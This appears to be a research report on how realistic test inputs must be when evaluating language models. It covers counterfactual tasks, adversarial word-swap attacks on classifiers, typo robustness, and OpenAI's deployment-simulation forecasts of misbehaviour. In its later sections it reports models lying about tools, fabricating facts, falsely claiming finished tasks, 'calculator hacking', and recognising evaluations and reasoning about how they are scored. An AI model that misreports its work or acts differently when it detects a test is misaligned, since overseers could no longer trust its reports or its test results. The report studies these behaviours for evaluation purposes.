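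On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the changed rule but clearly worse than under the usual one. In arithmetic, some fell from nearly perfect scores to almost zero. All of them did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so this pattern suggests that familiarity from training mattered. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap for two-digit addition but didn't close it.

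Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on habits tied to the usual rules. They acknowledged that part of the drop could come from the changed tasks being harder. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual key and then convert the note. They also warned that a truly new rule might have caused a larger drop, because the web probably contains examples of some of the changed tasks.

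Models that did better on tasks with ordinary rules tended to do better under the changed rules, and GPT-4's scores fell on harder versions under both. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against dismissing ordinary tests. The match was imperfect, since on a task about compass directions GPT-4 had the best ordinary score but also the largest drop.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to identify the skill that failed. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of written analogy about as well as people. Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, replied with puzzles that used shuffled alphabets, such as one beginning x y l k w b f z t n j. In that alphabet, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n", because n follows t. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such puzzles than on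 ones using the normal alphabet, and the critics argued that the models' earlier success had depended on the puzzles' similarity to their training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that they had designed many of their original tests from scratch, including a number puzzle on which GPT-3 beat human participants. They also argued that a shuffled alphabet requires a solver to find each letter's position in a list, and that language models were known to be poor at counting.

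Webb and colleagues gave the puzzles to 196 people, to GPT-4, and to GPT-4 with the ability to write and run code. GPT-4 alone did significantly worse than the people. With code, which it used mainly to look up letter positions, it did about as well as the people (p = 0.496). They concluded that the earlier failures came from difficulty with counting rather than an inability to draw analogies.

The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't test it in isolation. The researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from reasoning in words. Running GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of code. When the version with code refused to answer, the researchers also asked again until it did. That version answered only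 120 puzzles, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that it matched human performance.

Even if counting was the whole problem, the critics had found a real limit on what GPT-4 could do alone. Whether this limit matters in deployment depends on the model's tools. If the bank's assistant can use a calculator, evaluators should test it with one. A test without the calculator may still help researchers find which part of the system is weak.

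### Human scores on the same variants

A drop on an unfamiliar variant is easier to interpret when people have tried the variant too. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, some puzzles required a step of two letters instead of one. GPT-4 did worse on these, and people also did significantly worse (p < 0.001), but few would conclude that the participants couldn't understand analogies. If people's scores fall as much as a model's, the variant is probably just harder, but difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation when only the model's scores collapse.

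Human scores also depend on the test conditions. The participants each solved six puzzles in a session of at most ten minutes, for $3. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people might also do worse on changed rules under time pressure, but could adapt if they had enough time to think and revise. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to report how much time, practice and equipment each side had. A human baseline cannot show whether a model memorised the original questions, because the model could have memorised them even if the new versions were harder for everyone.

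### General ability and ordinary requests

A collapse in a model's score on base-9 addition is good evidence against the claim that it has a general ability to add, provided that it understood the rule. A smaller drop is weaker evidence, because the new task may be harder. But even a collapse is weak evidence about how well the model would add up a customer's charges, since customers use base 10. Wu and colleagues agree that a model competent only under the usual rules would still be useful.

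Changing the numbers in a benchmark question keeps it similar to real use. Hardly any user will send the exact problem about 31 blocks and 62 toys, but many will send sums that the model has never seen. If contamination raised a model's score on the original questions, its score on well-matched new versions probably better predicts how well it will work for users. Allowing only published benchmark questions would keep the test familiar to the model without making it more like deployment.

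The bank could build such a test from its own records by taking real queries about fees, replacing each amount with another within the range found in customers' accounts, and recalculating the correct answers. A drop in score on these queries would be evidence that customers could encounter errors. The bank would need to test the model it plans to use, because the models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and their scores may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

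## Human and automated checks on whether test inputs are realistic

An altered input is a poor test if the alteration makes it nonsense or changes the right answer. Evaluators can catch such inputs by asking people to read them or by using software that estimates how natural they are.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked the output of TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that attack text classifiers. The classifiers in this study judged whether reviews, mostly of films, were positive or negative. Both programs swap words for supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. Their developers claimed that the altered texts kept their meaning, stayed grammatical and looked unaltered.

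Many of the changes were poor. TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", and "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative both times, but a human reader might well call the second text negative too.

Human readers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "Agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. An automatic grammar checker found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. Readers shown a mixture of genuine sentences and TextFooler's versions told the two apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

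### Stricter thresholds and lower success rates

TextFooler already had an automatic check on its synonyms. It represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. TextFooler accepted any replacement with a similarity of at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose a stricter threshold of 0.9 for words and one of 0.98 for the embeddings of whole sentences. They also blocked any change that introduced a grammatical error. Readers now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, and they spotted altered sentences only 58.8% of the time.

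The attacks on BERT then mostly failed. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Dataset | Original TextFooler | All stricter checks | Stricter checks without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 |

The word threshold caused most of the fall. Removing only the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points, so the grammatical errors, though common, barely inflated the original figures.

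A threshold of 0.9 probably also blocks some swaps that readers would have accepted. The lower success rates come from one cautious search, and a better search might find more valid attacks on the same reviews.

Readers can also be sure of a text's label while doubting that the text has kept its meaning. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, found that 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks kept the original sentiment. In one negative film review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and readers still rated the review as very negative. The classifier was therefore wrong to change its label to "positive", even though the sentence no longer meant the same thing. Keeping the label is enough for a test of sentiment classification, but not for a test with paraphrases, which must keep the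 whole meaning.

Some word-swapping programs change the label readers give a text much more often than others. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people the output of nine such programs. Readers gave unaltered reviews the expected label 88.8% of the time and altered ones 71.9% of the time. The figure for TextFooler was 85.9%, not significantly different from that for unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE it was 55.4%, barely better than chance. Readers also identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, but the questionnaire had told them what to look for.

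### Robustness scores published without these checks

Attacks on the same BERT model succeed 86.6% or 10.6% of the time, depending entirely on which inputs the evaluators allow. A published success rate with no check on the inputs therefore can't be read as a failure rate on plausible text. It may even penalise correct behaviour, since a model that changes its classification when "riveting" becomes "baffling" scores worse than one that doesn't.

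Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack used a stricter word threshold of 0.75. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both search methods, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% with loose checks and 12.0% versus 10.6% with strict ones. It also needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

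People find the task hard too. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while preserving the sentiment and grammar. The workers fooled it on 48.8% of reviews, but only 58% of those reviews kept their original sentiment. About a third of the edited reviews contained more grammatical errors than the originals. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from allowing only single-word changes. Evaluators who want natural variants would probably do better to let writers rephrase whole sentences.

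These experiments used models and attack programs that are now several years old, so the percentages are not a guide to current chat models.

### Adversarial text that reads naturally

In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) generated new text instead of editing existing text. They used an explanation method, either LIME or Integrated Gradients, to find the words that most influenced a classifier. They then gave GPT-2, a small language model, those words and the opposite label, and had it write a new example. Crowdworkers judged whether each text was coherent, well formed and likely to be human-written. The table shows the results, in per cent, alongside those for TextFooler and HotFlip, another word-swapping program.

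| Method | Hate speech: natural | Hate speech: fooled classifier | Inference: natural | Inference: fooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53 | 69 | 57 | 57 |
| HotFlip | 27 | 30 | 64 | 33 |
| New text, using LIME | 67 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| New text, using Integrated Gradients | 73 | 21 | 89 | 27 |

The most natural texts fooled the classifier least often, but greater naturalness did not always mean less success. On hate speech, HotFlip and the LIME version both fooled it 30% of the time, although readers found the LIME version's texts natural more than twice as often as HotFlip's. The LIME version fooled a second classifier, which had not been used to generate the texts, 55% of the time, and TextFooler fooled it 59% of the time.

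The workers' agreement with one another was only moderate. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between workers, measured by κ, was 0.51 for hate speech and 0.52 for inference. If two workers would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.51 means they agree about three times in four. With three workers per text, many verdicts could change if different people rated the texts.

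"Natural" here also means only that a text looks like human writing. GPT-2 had been trained on texts that people wrote to fool models, so its output may not resemble what people usually post.

### Attack success recounted

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, recalculated the success of five attack programs against 19 models. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer became wrong, the right answer stayed the same, and a detector classified the altered text as real. GPT-4 judged what the right answer was, with an estimated error of 10–20%. The detector was a BERT model they had trained to distinguish real texts from versions altered by TextFooler.

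TextFooler's success rate against one model, GPT2-XL, fell from 94.9% to 6% on MNLI, an inference dataset. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them, fell by about 51 percentage points on MNLI and 20 on a news dataset.

This fall is partly because the earlier figures were exaggerated. On MNLI, three of the programs changed the right answer in about 40% of texts on average, and BAE did so even more often. But a 40-point correction would not lower TextFooler's figure from 94.9% to 6%, so the detector probably accounts for much of the rest. A detector is a defence, and if a company doesn't run one, the texts it would have caught still reach the model and fool it.

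The recount may also understate what an informed attacker could do. The programs stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, but an attacker who knew about the detector could keep searching for a text that changed the answer and evaded the detector. The detector also wrongly flagged 6.6% of genuine MNLI examples as attacks. At that rate, the bank's detector would wrongly flag about one in 15 genuine customer queries.

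### Generative models as validity checks

Software engineers had a similar problem with programs that generate test images for neural networks. Dola and colleagues checked such images, mainly with a variational autoencoder, and rejected 42% of them on average. This type of model compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. A model trained only on handwritten digits should rebuild digits well and other images badly. The researchers scored each test image by its reconstruction probability, which measures how well the rebuilt image matches the original.

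An image was judged invalid if its score fell below a threshold, which was chosen to best separate digits from pictures of clothing. The check made errors on fewer than 2% of these images. But a slightly distorted digit is much closer to a real digit than a shirt is, so the check's error rate on borderline images could be much higher.

Invalid images also made the tests look more thorough. The test generators aimed for high neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set level. In one network with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from the generator DeepXplore activated 36 neurons. Adding 100 invalid images raised the number of activated neurons to 42 and coverage from 69% to 81%. Across the networks, generators and coverage measures in the study, invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones 72% of the time. A developer who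 chose tests by coverage alone could therefore favor invalid images.

Dola and colleagues then modified DeepXplore to search for images with a high reconstruction probability as well as high coverage. The modified version produced 5.6 times as many valid images for the digit classifiers, and coverage by valid images was at least as high as before.

The share of images rejected as invalid depended on which generative model was used to check them. For three of the four digit classifiers, the autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of the images from a generator called DLFuzz, and for the fourth it rejected less than 1%. A second generative model rejected all the DLFuzz images. Dola and colleagues also avoided some datasets because of a known weakness in generative models. A model trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign a higher likelihood to pictures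 of house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on, so a high likelihood doesn't guarantee that an input belongs to the task.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared two automated validators with 220 human assessors. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. A digitally altered image of a dog can be valid in this sense without looking like a real photograph. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They had trouble with complex images and with simple ones that people could easily recognise but that differed from the training data.

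### Operational profiles

Validity checks determine which inputs may enter a test set, but not how many of each kind it should contain. For ordinary programs, software engineers addressed this with the operational profile, an idea Zhao later applied to language models. Testers list what users do with the software, estimate how often they do each thing, and allocate tests in the same proportions. If 30% of the bank's queries are about fees, 12% about lost cards and 0.1% about suspected fraud, a set of 1,000 tests would contain 300, 120 and 1.

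This test set is representative, but the bank would want to add more fraud queries and reweight the results, because a single one is too few to judge how well the model handles fraud.

An autoencoder's threshold works differently. It excludes an unusual input altogether, whereas a profile keeps it with a small weight.

### Likelihood thresholds on customer queries

A likelihood threshold for text uses a language model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it. The average surprisal of a text with n tokens is

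S(x) = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds 10.

Suppose that the bank's evaluators reject any query with an average above 6 bits, because only 1% of a sample of genuine queries scores higher. They check two queries (the numbers are invented):

| Query | Surprisal of each token | Average | Verdict |
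|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | 5, 2, 1, 6, 1, 4, 1 | 2.9 | accept |
| "y u chrage me overdarft fee" | 10, 5, 8, 11, 2, 5, 7, 12, 3 | 7.0 | reject |

The check wrongly treats the question about France as realistic because it is fluent, even though it has nothing to do with banking. It also wrongly flags the badly typed query, which an annoyed customer might send, because each misspelling splits into fragments to which the model assigns very low probability.

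Training the language model on the bank's own queries would help only a little. "Capital" might then contribute 12 bits instead of 6, but the average would rise only to 3.7. A better method is to train one model on bank queries and another on general text, then compare the probabilities they assign to the query. The question about France should be more probable under the general model, while the badly typed query would be more probable under the bank model, provided that the bank's training examples include similar typing.

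### Other checks on text

Comparing an altered query's embedding with the original's helps to show whether the meaning has survived, as in Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. Comparing a query's embedding with the closest ones in the bank's logs helps to show whether customers send anything like it. Embeddings are a rough guide to meaning, though. Morris and colleagues cite two sentence encoders whose results correlate at 0.78 and 0.87 with a standard set of similarity scores. "You charged me a fee" and "You never charged me a fee" may have similar embeddings, although the assistant should answer them differently. The comparison with the logs can also mislead, because genuine questions about the new student account may be far from everything in them.

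A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell real queries from artificial ones. It learns to recognize patterns specific to the programs that generated its artificial training examples. The detector in Gupta and colleagues' study, for example, was trained on artificial texts from TextFooler alone, and it was much worse at detecting texts from BAE. Passing a discriminator is therefore weak evidence that a query from a new generator is realistic.

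Human raters can consider meaning, grammar and context together, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. For the bank, the most useful question is whether a customer might send the message. Its call-centre staff could probably answer that better than crowdworkers, who can judge whether a person wrote a message but don't know the bank's customers.

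Messages sampled randomly from logs, including those in replayed conversations, don't need a plausibility check because customers sent them. Random sampling is also the only one of these methods that gets the frequencies of different kinds of messages right without further work.

### The users a filter removes

A filter that rejects only 1% of genuine queries may still reject a large share of those from a small group of customers. Suppose that 2% of the bank's queries come from customers who are still learning English, and that all the wrongly rejected queries are theirs. The filter then removes half of what those customers write. If the assistant serves them badly, the test results will largely fail to show it.

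Grammar checks carry the same risk. Morris and colleagues found that some kinds of error were at least ten times as common in the altered reviews as in the originals. Detected errors like "they does", for instance, rose from 7 to 78. Such errors are a reasonable sign of machine editing in film reviews by fluent writers, but someone learning English may well write "they does" in a message to a bank. Some dialects also have verb forms that a standard grammar checker marks as wrong.

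In their study of attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues left out programs that alter characters because people notice the changes easily and spell-checkers can reverse them. That makes sense for an attack such as a phishing email, which has to look genuine to its reader, but a test of ordinary service should keep typing errors.

### Tests with typing errors

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that simulates typing errors based on each language's keyboard layout and how people type with ten fingers. Human raters checked that its errors were realistic. Both small and large models did noticeably worse on text with these errors, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make them more robust.

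In a preliminary experiment, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into between 1 and 16 tokens of each input. Larger models lost some accuracy, but less than smaller ones. The experiment tested each model only on inputs it had answered correctly without typos, so accuracy began at 100% and could only fall. Some of the loss may therefore come from answers that any small edit would have changed. Testing the models on typo-free paraphrases of the same inputs could measure how much.

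Both studies simulate errors instead of collecting them from users. A good simulation can show what happens when a customer hits a neighbouring key, but not how many customers do this or what other mistakes they make. Language learners' errors, phonetic spellings and speech recognition output follow different patterns from neighbouring-key typos.

The bank could collect its own data by having staff write corrected copies of a random sample of logged queries that contain errors, then running the assistant on both versions. If the assistant answers 95% of the corrected queries properly but only 89% of the originals, and 20% of all queries contain errors, the errors lower overall accuracy by 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 percentage points. For a customer who makes mistakes in every message, they reduce accuracy by the full 6 points, so the bank should also report results separately for the groups of customers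 who make the most errors.

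## Evidence from real user conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether old conversations with users can predict how often a new model will misbehave. They took real conversations with one model, had its unreleased successor write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They call this method deployment simulation. After the release, they counted bad replies in the successor's own conversations and compared the two rates.

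### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random from ChatGPT traffic. They kept only the part of each conversation up to and including the sampled message, called the "prefix". The candidate model wrote a new reply to each prefix, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

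If Y is the deployed model and X the candidate, X → Y stands for X's replies to prefixes from Y's conversations. For each kind of misbehaviour c, the forecast is

r_c(X → Y), the share of those replies that show c,

and it should match r_c(X), the share of X's replies that show c after release. Y's prefixes are the test distribution, and X's later conversations are the deployment distribution.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached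 file. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle uploaded files, such as contracts.

The same grader checked replies before and after release, so a forecast predicts how often the grader will flag a reply. If the grader missed half of the model's lies both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly, but both would be half the true rate.

### Which forecasts were blinded

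Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so the researchers could use the four deployments to forecast three releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded, meaning the researchers finalized them before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team inspected the real rates until 21 April, which protects well against adjusting the forecasts to fit them. However, a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts.

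### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

The researchers predicted the direction of a change by comparing the simulated rates for the new and old models. Errors common to both simulations largely cancel. For harassment, the simulated rate rose from 27.5 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The comparison correctly predicted an increase, though the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was far too low.

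They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine kinds of disallowed content. With three releases, that gives 27 cases:

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation did much better than the difficult prompts on large changes, but no better on small ones. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all 4 right, and the difficult prompts got 2 right.

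The gap between 12 and 7 also depends heavily on one category. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases, and the study counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10, a gap that could easily be luck. But the real rate of extremist content did change each time, and a test that every model passes can't help predict such a change.

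### Difficult prompts from real users

OpenAI had collected the difficult prompts from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved, so every one would pass a check for plausibility. They were unrepresentative only because OpenAI had chosen them for causing failures, and Bowman describes the same problem with test sets built this way. Realistic prompts can therefore be poor predictors of a model's behavior in real use solely because of how they were selected.

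For help with violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.1 also gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the difficult prompts about hate, roughly 400 times its rate in ordinary use.

To turn such percentages into forecasts of the real rate, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category,

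log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts and q is the real rate. They had only three earlier models to fit each line to, so the lines were fragile. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line turned that into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A longer history of models might have made the difficult prompts look better.

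For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates than the difficult prompts' forecasts in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047 for the average score). They had been closer in 8 of the 9 before the researchers corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts. The researchers found and corrected the mistake after seeing the real rates, and they say the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

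### No overall gain over last time's rate

A much cheaper forecast is that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this, and for GPT-5.4 it did not. They scored each forecast p by

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N,

where the grader flagged K of N real replies and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). An earlier version of this comparison looked kinder to the simulation because of a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates.

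Some of the individual forecasts were very good and others very bad. The rates here are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

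In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, it implied that the problem would nearly disappear, but the real rate tripled. The score gives most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour and to large errors, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have scored almost the same.

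The simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first result makes the simulation look better than it is, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be. Developers most need to know about large changes, but a method that also raises false alarms about stable categories is harder to act on.

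OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rate. The study reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates over 60 cases. Because the real rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, any forecast that separates common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour will correlate well with them, so the high correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

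The rate of misbehaviour measured in an earlier deployment can't reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later detected it by running an automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies. This is one fairly common behaviour found in hindsight, so it's limited evidence that the audit would catch others. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends keeping adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

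### Old conversations and an imperfect environment

A forecast can fail because users have started to ask for different things, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

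The first factor measures the error from using old conversations, because the model and the test environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. The second measures the error from the test environment, because the prefixes come from the right deployment. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most about 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment explains a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software running the model differed from the software ChatGPT uses, which they say they have since fixed.

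A test can use representative messages and still be unrealistic. If the bank replays August's question about an overdraft fee in October, the new model has to see the customer's account as it stood in August. Given the October balance, it might correctly say that there is no overdraft, and a grader would mark the reply as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes a related point in its title about tests run through an API, the connection that other software uses to reach a model.

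The problem is worst for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a third model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

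That is a large improvement, but both the judge and the simulator were versions of GPT-5.4, and a different judge might detect other clues. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real internal use, which is a better sign. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but didn't compare them with its behavior after release.

Using old conversations may have caused little error partly because the models were so similar. The prefixes include the older model's replies, and users write differently to a more capable model. Rates also varied considerably within a single deployment, often by more than they differed between successive models, although OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models at the same time. Williams and colleagues conclude that prefixes from the most recent conversations would probably work better than prefixes from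 the longer periods they used.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

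Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent ChatGPT conversations, off by an average factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75. They correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for outsiders who have no better data, but too weak to show which of two similar models is safer. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which graders use to spot dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of dishonesty from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference.

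Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of WildChat's forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that they associate with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to work in the background. Errors that large are hard to reconcile with the average error of 2.44 in the main study. The extra models may account for some of the difference, and a ratio between two rates can become very large when one is close to zero. It is still plausible that WildChat predicts these behaviours less well, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

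WildChat's users are unusual too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind but says heavy users dominate it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared a newer release of WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. WildChat's mix of topics was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its least active users.

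The newer release contains 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025, so outdated data should be less of a problem. But according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version leaves out conversations that were flagged as toxic. An auditor who used it to estimate how often a model produces hate or harassment would miss many of the conversations most likely to lead to such output.

### Artificial tests that gave the same ranking

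Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 read each model's replies to 10,000 prompts and flagged anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to draw out deception, sabotage and other serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

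This result counts against the view that tests must resemble ordinary use, since Petri's scenarios are entirely artificial and unlike most of what people ask. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up.

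Neither ranking has been checked against how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use, so both could contain the same mistakes. The models also seem to vary widely in quality, based on how similar the trends over time were, and almost any reasonable test can rank very different models. The judge was an OpenAI model rating OpenAI's competitors, and although the order hardly changed with a different judge, that judge was also from OpenAI.

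### Tests that a model can recognise

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. Second, a monitor flagged places where the model had written in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, a monitor flagged "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model was being overseen or scored.

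| Source | Labelled an evaluation | Wrote about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

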